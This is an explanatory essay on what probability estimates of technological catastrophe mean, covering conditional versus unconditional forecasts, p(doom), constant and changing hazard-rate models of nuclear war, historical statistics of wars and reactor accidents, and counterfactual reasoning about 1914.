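# Fixed probability and contingency in estimates of technological catastrophe

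## What it means to give a catastrophe a probability

Researchers who study technological catastrophe estimate how likely nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or artificial intelligence are to cause destruction on a very large scale. They usually give the answer as a percentage, sometimes per year and sometimes for a whole century. Critics reply that the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet, and some of them conclude that no such percentage exists. Part of the trouble is that people use much the same words for quite different claims. Compare:

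- This atom has a 1% chance of decaying this year.
- Nuclear war has a 1% chance each year.
- I put AI catastrophe at 10%.

The probability in the sentence about the atom is a chance, meaning that it belongs to the world and would be the same if nobody had ever thought about atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists this as one of three concepts of probability. The other two are the degree to which evidence supports a claim (for example, geological data make a major Californian earthquake likely this decade) and a particular person's confidence, which philosophers call a credence and measure from 0 to 1. Chances of decay are unusually easy to check. A physicist who watches a million such atoms for a year should count about 10,000 decays, give or take a couple of hundred, and that frequency is strong evidence for the 1%. Some philosophers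 go further and define probability as the frequency in an endless run of trials. On their view a one-off event has no probability, which is one reason for the complaint that nobody can put a number on the end of civilisation.

"Nuclear war has a 1% chance each year" gives a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A radioactive atom's hazard rate stays the same as the atom ages, but the rate for nuclear war may change. The observed frequency is also little help in estimating it. The world has gone about eighty years since 1945 without a nuclear war. The probability of this would be about 45% if the risk were 1% every year, and still about 20% if it were 2%. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public key cryptography, discusses the risk with the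 internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, who prefers to do so without numbers. Hellman grants that nobody can tell 1% a year from 2%, but he still thinks a simple estimate is enough to show that the risk is unacceptable.

Analysts therefore build the figure out of parts. Hellman's *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) considers only crises that involve Cuba. He put the rate of events that could start one at 6% a year, the probability that such an event grows into a major crisis at 33%, and the probability that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50%. Multiplying these gives roughly 0.2% to 1% a year. The events he had in mind were government actions: the American missiles that went into Turkey from 1961, a naval blockade of Cuba that Washington threatened to re-impose in the 1980s, and a missile defence system in eastern Europe. So the 6% is already an estimate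 of how often governments make a certain kind of choice. *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, takes a broader approach, combining the historical record with expert views and forecasters' predictions. It estimates about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia.

It is harder to say what would make such a figure true than what would support it. There may be an objective chance of nuclear war, as there is of radioactive decay, but nobody has a way to measure it. A more modest interpretation is that the analyst is expressing a degree of belief as a rate. The figure is well supported if its components fit the historical record and the analyst's other forecasts have held up.

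"I put AI catastrophe at 10%" explicitly states a credence. It is true if the speaker really is that confident, even if the evidence does not justify that confidence. The sentence gives no date, so nobody can turn it into a hazard rate, and it does not define the event. People often call this number p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Not everyone uses the term that way. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that it is used variously for AI takeover, extinction and the loss of all value in the future, and expects quite different numbers for each.

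### Forecasts with and without an "if"

Suppose a forecaster thinks two rival states have a 40% probability of signing an arms treaty. She puts war in the following decade at 2% if they sign and 12% if they do not. Her overall probability of war is then

P(war) = 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%.

The 2% and the 12% are conditional forecasts. Each gives the probability of an event if a stated policy or condition holds. The 8% is an unconditional forecast, which averages over everything people might do, including their response to the danger. Once the rivals have signed or refused, the forecaster replaces the 8% with one of the other two figures. The 8% was a sound summary of what she believed beforehand, although the risk is 2% in one of the futures she imagines and 12% in the other.

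Published estimates often mix the two kinds. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the probability of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and Ord says this already allows for substantial efforts to reduce the danger. If humanity carried on as usual, he would put it at about twice that. A reader who takes one in six as the risk of doing nothing therefore understates Ord's estimate by a factor of about two. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that Ord offers the figures to show the right order of magnitude and warns against treating them as precise or fully objective, so the error is tolerable for some purposes.

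Conditional probabilities also let a forecaster build a single figure in steps. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses an estimate based on four layers of safety that could each allow humanity to survive AI: a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment (AI systems whose goals are compatible with human survival) and oversight. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. Its probability is the probability that the first layer fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the probability of catastrophe would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. People choose whether to provide oversight, so one of the four factors is a forecast of human conduct.

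### Two meanings of "contingent"

Critics of single-number estimates often say that the future is contingent, a word with two meanings. Philosophers of biology have separated them because Stephen Jay Gould used both when he asked whether evolution would turn out the same way if the tape of life were replayed. Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, calls one unpredictability, meaning that things could go differently from the same starting point. The other is causal dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on what came before. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, draw the same contrast between "contingent per se" and "contingent upon".

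An event can have either property without the other. The decay of the atom this year could easily have gone otherwise, but nobody could have prevented it by changing an earlier event. A town below a very strong dam depends on the dam for its survival, since the river would otherwise sweep the houses away. But the dam was never close to failing, so the town's survival could not easily have gone otherwise. Beatty's example of an outcome that does not depend on its past is a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which would have ended up there from any starting point inside the lip.

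To prevent a disaster, it helps more to know what it depends on than to know that it might not happen. A war that could start from a random fault in a warning computer is contingent in the sense that it might not happen, but a government can't act on this until someone finds a condition that makes the fault less likely or less dangerous. Ereshefsky and Turner describe a way to state such dependence in numbers, which they credit to the philosopher Eric Desjardins. If a history has two forks, and each has a probability of 0.5 of going the way that leads to the outcome, the outcome has a probability of 0.25. Lowering the first probability to 0.2 lowers the outcome's probability to 0.1. In this sense, an outcome is contingent on a condition when changing the condition changes the outcome's probability. This kind of contingency is compatible with assigning probabilities, since it is defined in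 terms of them.

Ereshefsky and Turner also point out that a historically contingent outcome can be highly probable, so a forecaster who gives a disaster a 90% probability isn't necessarily calling it inevitable. They add that some outcomes would happen despite almost any change in individual decisions. They cite Kim Sterelny's "robust process explanations", in which institutions and population-level forces produce the result whoever is in charge, and Peter Turchin's claim that all empires go through cycles of chronic instability. Someone could similarly argue that each crisis in an arms race might have gone another way, but that a long enough series of them ends in war. People can debate this without deciding whether the universe is deterministic. Beatty ties contingency to indeterminism, but Ereshefsky and Turner answer that people in a deterministic world would still lack the information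 to foresee what happens, and would still want to know what it depended on.

A credence alone does not show how contingent its holder thinks the outcome is. Two people might both give a catastrophe a 10% probability. One thinks that events over the coming decades will settle the outcome, and that one in ten of the ways they could unfold ends badly. The other thinks the outcome is already settled, with a 10% probability that the problem is impossible to solve and a 90% probability that everyone is safe whatever they do. Forethought's *Is flourishing predetermined?* calls the first kind of credence "chancy" and the second "predetermined". It draws practical advice from comparing them, including that, other things equal, people should work on problems whose true difficulty they know better.

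### Change, choice and the single number

The dispute over stating catastrophe as a number conflates three questions: whether the risk changes over time, whether anyone's choices can change it, and whether people should use one number to describe it. Many critics argue that people should not use one number because the risk changes over time or because choices can change it, but this conclusion does not follow.

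A person can say yes to all three. She may believe that the risk of nuclear war was far higher in October 1962, when President Kennedy gave odds on it, than in an ordinary year, and that diplomats can lower it now. Suppose she puts the risk at 2% this year. Next year it will be 1% if current talks succeed and 4% if they fail, and she thinks the two outcomes equally likely. Her average risk for next year is then 2.5%, and her probability of war within the two years is 1 − (0.98 × 0.975), or about 4.5%. That single figure accounts for a risk that changes over time and depends on what diplomats do. By contrast, the atom's hazard rate never changes and nobody's choices affect it, and one number describes it completely.

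The best case for the single number starts from this averaging. A forecaster can weigh human decisions by how likely they are, just as she weighs storms or equipment failures. Bookmakers do this before every election. A number also lets us compare dangers. Hellman points out that if nuclear deterrence failed at a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, about the probability that an extinction-level asteroid hits the Earth, the risk would be acceptable, while at 1% a year it plainly would not be. The two rates differ by a factor of a million, so even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred is enough to distinguish them. In conversation, asking for a number is a quick way to learn where people stand. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of someone at a leading AI company. If they answer below 1%, the discussion should turn to the basic arguments, and if they answer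 80%, it should turn to what they should be doing. Others can also score a forecaster's credence. Under the Brier rule, a standard method, a forecaster who states probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If her real credence is q, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by stating her real credence.

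For catastrophes, scoring is the weakest part of that case. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. If the century passes safely, a forecast of 10% receives a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 1% receives 0.0001, a gap too small to show who judged better. Evidence of a forecaster's skill therefore has to come from their record on more frequent events, and that skill may not carry over to catastrophes. Conditional forecasts are even harder to score because only the forecast whose condition occurs can be tested. If the rivals sign the treaty, nobody learns whether 12% was the right probability without it.

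The best argument against a single number is that it doesn't show which choices would raise or lower the risk. The forecaster described earlier reached 8% from 2% with a treaty and 12% without. A colleague who thinks the risk is 8% either way would report the same figure, but only the forecaster has reason to work hard for the treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, makes this complaint in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He says people with the same number may have "wildly different models", and he wants "action-conditional doom" instead. The other objection is that a single number encourages fatalism. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the probability of doom "badly misleading" because people can make choices that render disaster almost inevitable and others that render it extremely unlikely.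 He grew frustrated with the term after repeatedly hearing staff at AI companies use it as though their own decisions didn't affect the outcome. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* similarly objects that people treat the figure like the Planck constant, a fixed quantity of physics.

Averaging shows that a number can exist while the choices remain open, which some critics deny, but Yudkowsky's objection still stands because nobody can recover the 2% and the 12% from the 8%. The obvious remedy is to give the conditional figures alongside the total, and some defenders of the total already lean that way. One commenter replied to Yudkowsky's thread that it would be "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate of AI takeover, but also said that the most valuable numbers are conditional on how people try to reduce the risk. The charge of fatalism is a claim about psychology. Nielsen bases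 it on conversations he has had, which are a reason to take it seriously but fall well short of a measurement.

How much the omission matters also depends on who is speaking. A fixed probability is one treated as unaffected by the decision under discussion, so the same risk can be fixed for one person but not for another. A householder deciding whether to dig a shelter can reasonably take the 8% as given, because her digging will not affect the treaty. The diplomat negotiating the treaty cannot, and the AI company staff whom Nielsen heard are much closer to the diplomat's position.

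## Models with a constant yearly risk, and what happens when the risk changes

Suppose war has the same probability p in every year that the world enters at peace. The probability of getting through one year without war is 1 − p, and the probability of getting through n years is that number multiplied by itself n times. So

P(at least one war in n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 1% a year, the result for a century is about 63%. Adding up a hundred risks of 1% would give 100%, which is too high because the sum counts a century with two wars twice. Over short periods the two methods nearly agree, and over long ones they part company:

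| Yearly probability | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | practically 100% |

Rethink Priorities' estimate of 1.1% a year would come to 67% over a century only if the rate stayed constant.

Martin Hellman thinks people understand a yearly probability better as a "time horizon", the inverse of that probability. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), he gives a war with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year a time horizon of 1,000 years. A child born today, with a life expectancy of 78 years, would have nearly a 10% chance of dying in such a war, assuming that it killed most people. The horizon sounds safer than that because it is much longer than a lifetime. Hellman compares the risk with that of living among 1,000 nuclear power plants, each designed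 to fail catastrophically no more than once in a million years, or of skydiving twice a week. He suspects that most people would refuse any horizon shorter than 10,000 years. He also warns that a 1,000-year horizon does not mean we should expect to survive for 1,000 years, because the risk varies with time.

### Nuclear roulette and Snow's certainty

Hellman had drawn a much stronger conclusion from the same formula in 1985, in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*. He divided history into two states, armed defence and global war. The world entered global war in 1914 and 1939, and left it in 1918 and 1945. He argued that there might be no way back from a nuclear war, which would make global war what mathematicians call an absorbing state. The world would then be like someone playing Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, who has a 17% chance of dying on the first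 pull of the trigger, 67% within six pulls and 97% within twenty. Adding chambers would only delay the death. Hellman calculates in *Nuclear War* that with 600 chambers and one pull a day, the chance of dying in the first month is still about 5%.

In Hellman's nuclear version of Russian roulette, every small war, every threat of force, and every day on which a missile or a computer can fail is another pull of the trigger. Hellman concluded that a third world war was "a mathematical certainty" on the current path, and that neither freezing nor halving the arsenals would change this. He argued that the world would be safe only if war became unthinkable, because then nobody would be pulling the trigger.

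In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow predicted that "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He had just listed accident, folly and madness as possible causes, so one accidental explosion would have made the prediction true. People often credit the word "certainty" to Snow, and the political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), reports that in 1960 Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", but Snow's essay does not use that phrase or predict a war.

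Snow also made his certainty conditional on the powers reaching no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union accelerating, and China and several other states acquiring a stock of bombs within six years. Events only partly met these conditions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but "several other states" did not follow within six years. Between Snow's prediction and the end of 1970, there was no nuclear explosion by accident or in war, although the conventional explosives in several American hydrogen bombs detonated when bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

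Snow's forecast applies the constant-rate model to individual weapons. If each of N weapons has the same small probability q of exploding in a year, the probability of at least one explosion in n years is 1 − (1 − q)^(Nn). For any q above zero, this approaches 1 if people keep enough weapons for long enough. Snow could fairly call this a statistical truth, but it does not give a date. For an explosion to be 99% likely within ten years with 20,000 weapons, roughly the world's stock in 1960, q would have to be about 1 in 43,000 per year. Snow gave no figure for q, and his argument also depended on q staying constant. But engineers could lower it, for instance with locks that prevent unauthorised use, which became widespread only after the Cuban crisis.

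### When the yearly risk changes

Nye objects that the coin-flip model assumes independent flips, whereas in human affairs one outcome can change the odds of the next. He argues that the probability of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962.

He is right that the odds move, but the multiplication survives his objection. Let h₁ be the probability of war in the first year, h₂ the probability of war in the second year given that none came in the first, and so on. The probability of n years without war is then exactly

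(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ),

however strongly one year influences the next, because each h already takes the preceding peace into account. What Nye has refuted is the assumption that all the h's are equal.

When h is small, 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of the h's. If h(s) is the hazard rate at time s, the relation is exact:

P(no war by time t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds.

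H is the total hazard, which can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A risk of 1% a year for three centuries gives a total hazard of 3 and a 95% probability of war. If H grows without limit, the probability of lasting peace goes to zero. If H levels off, war may never come, even though every year carries some risk.

If the risk of nuclear war starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the first decade contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the total hazard, the second 0.05, and the third 0.025. The infinite series sums to 0.2, half of it from the first decade, so the probability that war ever happens is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, made the same kind of calculation with a faster decline. In the passage that Nye quotes, the risk starts at 1% and falls each year to 80% of the previous year's level. The total is 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05, which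 gives a 5% chance that nuclear war ever happens.

In *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989), Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues proved the general result, assuming a starting probability of war and an annual reduction factor. Whatever the starting probability, a constant reduction factor keeps the eventual probability of war below 1. The eventual probability goes to 1 if there is no reduction, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate. Suppose diplomats cut the risk by 10% in the first year, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third, and so on, each cut nine-tenths the size of the one before. The risk falls every year, but it levels off at about 36% of its starting value and then stays almost constant. If they instead cut the risk by 10% every year, starting from 1% a year, the total hazard is about 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the chance of war ever happening is about 10%. In that formula,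 doubling the annual percentage cut lowers the total hazard as much as halving the starting risk, which fits the emphasis that Avenhaus and colleagues place on the reduction factor.

Hellman was mathematically wrong to claim in 1985 that war is inevitable as long as its probability stays above zero, whether or not that probability varies. The yearly risk has to stay above some fixed positive level, or at least fall slowly enough for the total to be infinite. Such a floor arguably exists, since nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build the weapons, as both Hellman and Nye observe. How much a floor matters depends on its height. A floor of 1 in 100 million per year makes war certain in the end, but the cumulative probability would take about 69 million years to reach 50%. Even without a floor, war is certain if the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of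 1% in the third, and so on, because the total is infinite, but the cumulative probability reaches 50% only after about 10³⁰ years. Governments plan for decades, or a century or two at most, so the risk that builds up in that time is far more useful to them than whether the infinite sum converges.

Hellman's later work treats the risk as variable. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020) calls the past risk "highly time-varying", with its peak during the Cuban missile crisis. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) estimates that the world used to pull the trigger once every fifteen years and has pulled it once a year since Russia invaded Ukraine. In the 2020 paper, however, Hellman defends a constant rate for forecasting, arguing that nobody can tell when the next crisis will come.

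That defence works if only the timing of crises is unknown. Suppose that crises begin unpredictably, in one year out of fifteen, and that 15% of them end in war. A quiet year then carries no risk and a crisis year carries 15%, but 1% is still the right forecast for every future year, and it compounds in the ordinary way. Compounding overstates the risk when the 1% also covers doubt about the rate itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year. Her probability for next year is 1.05%, which compounds to 65% over a century. But the two rates give 10% and 87% over a century, so the correct figure is their average, 48%. The figures differ because each peaceful year would make her think the lower rate more likely. How far the peace since 1945 should shift anyone's estimate is a separate dispute.

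### Dangers that last and dangers of passage

A hazard rate suits a danger that lasts as long as some condition lasts. Two hostile states with missiles on alert run a risk every day, and twenty years of this is about twice as dangerous as ten. Other dangers come from a single change from one condition to another. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first kind a state risk and the second a step risk. Toby Ord calls the second a "transition risk". Bostrom illustrates step risk with a minefield, where running across twice as fast does not halve the danger. His main example is the creation of machines far more intelligent than people.

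Confusing a one-time risk with a yearly risk leads to bad arithmetic. Suppose someone estimates the danger of a certain transition at 10% and expects it within the century. Spread over a hundred years, this looks like 0.1% a year. A reader who extends that rate to a thousand years gets 63%, although the danger is still 10%, because the transition happens once. The distinction also affects decisions about timing. Suppose existing dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and the transition carries a 5% risk if people attempt it now. Ten years of delay add about one percentage point of risk from the existing dangers. Delay then improves the chance of survival if the extra preparation brings the 5% below about 4%. This calculation already accounts for a transition that would end the existing dangers, because it counts the ten extra years of exposure to them.

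A constant rate is easiest to justify for natural threats to the human species. Diplomacy does not affect how often asteroids strike or very large volcanoes erupt, and the processes behind these events change little over thousands of years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate how large the total natural risk could be. If the yearly probability of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second, or roughly 0.1% per century. The longer record of the genus *Homo* gives an upper bound about ten times lower. They also find the result consistent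 with the extinction rates of other mammals.

The argument needs no list of threats, so it covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of. As the three researchers state, it does not cover nuclear or biological war, because our ancestors never faced them and 200,000 years of survival is therefore no evidence about those risks. Some natural risks are also no longer fixed. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit, so the risk from asteroids now depends, in principle, on what people choose to do.

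### Whether steady frequencies leave room for choice

Wars, crimes and accidents result from human decisions, yet their numbers can stay steady from year to year. In the nineteenth century this led some people to doubt whether the decisions made any difference. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer who turned to social statistics, noticed that French courts tried 6,988 people for serious crimes in 1826, 6,929 in 1827, 7,396 in 1828 and 7,373 in 1829. He wrote that society pays its budget of prisons and scaffolds more regularly than its taxes. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle went further in his *History of Civilization in England* (1857). London had 266 suicides in 1846 and 256, 247, 213 and 229 in the next four years. Buckle inferred that in a given state of society a certain number of people must end their own lives, by a law that individual wishes cannot resist.

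Quetelet argued that if the state of society produces crimes, legislators can reduce them by changing it, and he found this consoling. John Stuart Mill, in later editions of *A System of Logic*, accepted Buckle's regularities but denied that they made anybody's act inevitable. A yearly total reflects both circumstances that a whole population shares, such as its laws and education, and motives particular to each person, which largely cancel out in a large population.

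Probability theory makes Mill's point exact. If two million people decide independently, each with a probability of about 1 in 8,300 of committing some act in a given year, the expected number of acts is about 242, the average of Buckle's five figures. Chance will typically move the total by about 16 either way (the square root of 242), and Buckle's counts vary by about as much as this assumption implies. The total can therefore be steady even when each case could have gone the other way, because the cases are numerous and independent. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell mentioned Buckle when he drew the parallel with gases, whose pressure is constant although each molecule moves erratically.

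Around 1879 the German economist Wilhelm Lexis turned the idea into a test. If a series of counts varies more than it would if the events were independent and their rate constant, then either the rate is changing or the events influence one another. Quetelet's figures fail this test. They average about 7,170, so chance alone would typically move them by around 85, but each of the four years differs from the average by 180 or more. Either the French rate was changing during the years he offered as proof of regularity, or defendants were coming to court in groups.

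When shared circumstances change, the total changes too, even if everyone remains as free as before. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most of Europe. It attributes the fall to the gas industry's removal of carbon monoxide from the household supply during those years. Buckle's law applied only "in a given state of society", which a decision about gas had changed.

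#### The timing of wars

Wars are not independent of one another, yet they fit a constant rate surprisingly well. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, counted the wars that began in each year from 1500 to 1931 and published the result in 1944. If wars start at random at a constant average rate, their yearly counts follow the Poisson distribution. The probability of k wars starting in a year is then e^(−m) mᵏ/k!, where m is the average number per year, 0.69 in Richardson's data.

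| Wars beginning in a year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| Years expected at a constant rate | 216 | 150 | 52 | 12 | 2 |

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) repeats the exercise with modern methods for the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. It restates results that Clauset published in 2018. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars are consistent with a constant rate. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, a distribution in which a few events are far larger than the rest.

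This matters for the "long peace", historians' name for the decades since 1945 without a great-power war. Clauset calls a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the historical starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. In 62% of these simulated histories, there was a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Clauset concludes that the long peace cannot yet be distinguished from chance. Large wars would have to continue at the post-war rate for about another century before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

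He tests whether a quiet stretch turns up anywhere in the record, which is a lenient standard. A narrower test looks only at the last 64 of the 181 years. If each of the 24 large wars were equally likely to fall in any year, five or fewer would fall in that period about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence of a decline, and weaker still because people picked 1945 as the dividing line after seeing what followed. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), however, lists other studies that find possible change points in 1950 and 1965 for interstate wars, and around 1950 for a broader set of wars, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as further candidates.

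The data cannot rule out a moderate fall in the risk of a large war. Clauset writes that a change may have occurred, but not a dramatic one. Elsewhere in the chapter he makes the stronger claim that the probability of a large war appears to have stayed constant despite all the efforts to lower it. The cautious claim is better supported, because a test that needs another hundred years of data to detect a halving of the rate can hardly show that the rate has stayed the same.

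Even a truly constant number of wars would not show that the efforts had failed. Clauset suggests that opposing trends may be offsetting each other. European states settled into peace after 1945, while conflicts became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A constant total could also hide a fall in the average risk of war between two states, because the number of states has grown. When that number doubles, the number of pairs that could fight roughly quadruples, so the same number of wars would mean that the average pair had become about a quarter as likely to fight. Clauset warns against relying on this calculation, because pairs of states do not start wars independently and the risk differs greatly between them.

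#### Accidents at nuclear plants

Reactors allow a better test because the events are more numerous, researchers know how many plants were running, and the industry made identifiable changes after its worst accidents. Some nuclear experts nevertheless consider the risk unknowable. They argue that engineers alter the plants after every accident, so no two accidents happen to the same system and statistics have no stable basis. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, reply that insurers face this difficulty all the time, since their customers also learn from past losses, and still find regularities good enough to set prices by.

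One study covers 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimates the cost of each in 2013 dollars. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million, per operating reactor, fell from the 1970s onwards. It dropped markedly after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and separate trends before and after that date fit the data better than a single trend. The rate has been roughly stable since then, and the study estimates it at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year for 2015. With nearly 400 plants in operation, that is about one such accident a year worldwide.

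The size of the damage also changed, but earlier, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. That accident led to full-scale control-room simulators for each plant, plant-specific risk models and new emergency procedures. Among accidents above the $20 million threshold, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents became larger relative to the rest. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 alone accounts for about 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues note that better control of complex systems often suppresses small failures but leads to more, or larger, extreme ones. They also note that operators may have begun to report more of the small accidents, which would lower the median without making any plant safer. The timing doesn't prove that Chernobyl caused the drop in frequency either. Still,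 the accident rate clearly fell while people were changing how they ran the plants, and then stayed level for a quarter of a century.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five events with damage to a reactor core in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, whereas a design figure of 1 in 10,000 per year implies about one. The total depends on how one counts Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled three reactors and their cores melted. If the meltdowns are counted as three independent failures, the total is five, and the chance of at least that many at the design rate is under 2%. If they are counted as a single event, the total is three, and the chance of at least three is between 8 and 19%, which is only weak evidence against the design figure. The tsunami does, however, undermine the assumption of independence, on which the steadiness of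 Buckle's totals rested.

The same weakness affects any attempt to estimate the rate of nuclear war from small incidents. American warning systems produced 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980, according to Hellman, or about 2,500 a year. If each had one chance in a million of starting a war, the yearly risk from this source would be 0.25%, and officers could roughly halve it by making their checks twice as reliable. But a crisis makes every alert that occurs during it more dangerous, so most of the yearly risk could come from a few days and depend on how leaders behaved then.

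## Contingency in history: July 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis

The most important few days in the history of nuclear risk came during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Historians have argued for sixty years about how close the crisis came to nuclear war. They disagree about the evidence and about what it means to say that history could have gone differently.

E. H. Carr, a British historian of the Soviet Union, gave a sceptical answer in *What Is History?* (1961). He imagines that Jones, driving home from a party after drinking too much, in a car with bad brakes, kills Robinson at a blind corner as Robinson crosses the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would be alive if he had not smoked, but nobody would try to make the roads safer by campaigning against smoking. Carr accepted that accidents change history, but he thought historians should look for causes that also operate elsewhere,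 such as drink and bad brakes, and he dismissed speculation about what might have happened as a parlour game. His advice is useful for deciding what to repair but less useful for estimating danger, because a road is still dangerous if people survive only when nobody happens to be crossing.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical Contingency* (1997), treats contingency as a matter of degree. She calls an outcome contingent to the extent that small changes in initial conditions would have led to a different kind of result, and necessary to the extent that many different starting points lead to it, as with Beatty's marble in the bowl. How contingent an outcome is can depend on how it is described. "Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914" describes something much more sensitive to small changes than "the great powers of Europe fought a major war in the early twentieth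 century".

Nobody can rerun 1914 to measure its sensitivity, so historians use counterfactuals. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow defends the practice in *Forbidden Fruit* (2010), and a 1996 collection edited by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin sets out rules for doing it well. Three of the tests matter most here:

- **A small change.** The story should alter as little of real history as possible. A Germany without generals in 1914 fails, because the author would have to rewrite decades to get there.
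- **A stated causal chain.** The author should give every step from the change to the different outcome, so that others can attack the weak ones. Long chains are fragile. Five steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have only a 33% chance of all happening.
- **Consistency with the record.** The people in the story should act on what they knew and wanted at the time.

Lebow adds a complication. Even if the change prevents the event, later developments may bring history back to much the same place.

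### July 1914

On the morning of 28 June 1914, a conspirator in Sarajevo threw a bomb at the car of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The bomb wounded several other people, and the archduke wanted to visit them in hospital. Officials changed his route, but nobody told the driver, who took the original turning. When he stopped to reverse, Gavrilo Princip shot the archduke from a few feet away. Five weeks later most of the great powers were at war.

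The small change is a sentence spoken to a driver, and Lebow explains how it could have affected whether war broke out. Franz Ferdinand was a powerful opponent of war in Vienna, where the chief of the general staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, had by one count proposed attacking Serbia 25 times in 1913 alone. The assassination removed Franz Ferdinand and gave Conrad's side a reason for war that the emperor and the Germans would accept. Lebow also argues that the war needed three developments with largely separate causes to coincide: Austria-Hungary's fear of decline, the German generals' wish to fight before Russia finished rearming, and Russia's resolve not to back down as it had in 1909. He thinks they coincided for only a few years, and that without a trigger in that time the danger might have passed.

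According to structural accounts, another trigger would have started the war. The great powers had formed two blocs, their war plans rewarded whoever mobilised first, and they had already been through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and over the Balkans in 1908 and 1912. William Thompson, in *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003), agrees with Lebow that several causal chains had to converge, but argues that the density of great-power rivalries made this likely. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, likewise compared the incidents that set off American bombing in Vietnam to streetcars, meaning that another would soon come along.

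Sarajevo was an unusual trigger for a war, however, because the assassination killed Franz Ferdinand, who had been holding Conrad back. A border clash or a quarrel over a port would not have done that. The earlier crises support both sides, because they kept occurring but ended without a general war. If each had carried a 50% chance of a general war, Europe would have had only a 6% chance of getting through all four. At 20% each, the chance of getting through would have been 41%, and the chance of a general war in the next four crises would have been 59%. The record is therefore consistent with underlying conditions that were moderately dangerous. The war of 1914 could have been avoidable even if some general war in the following decade was more likely than not.

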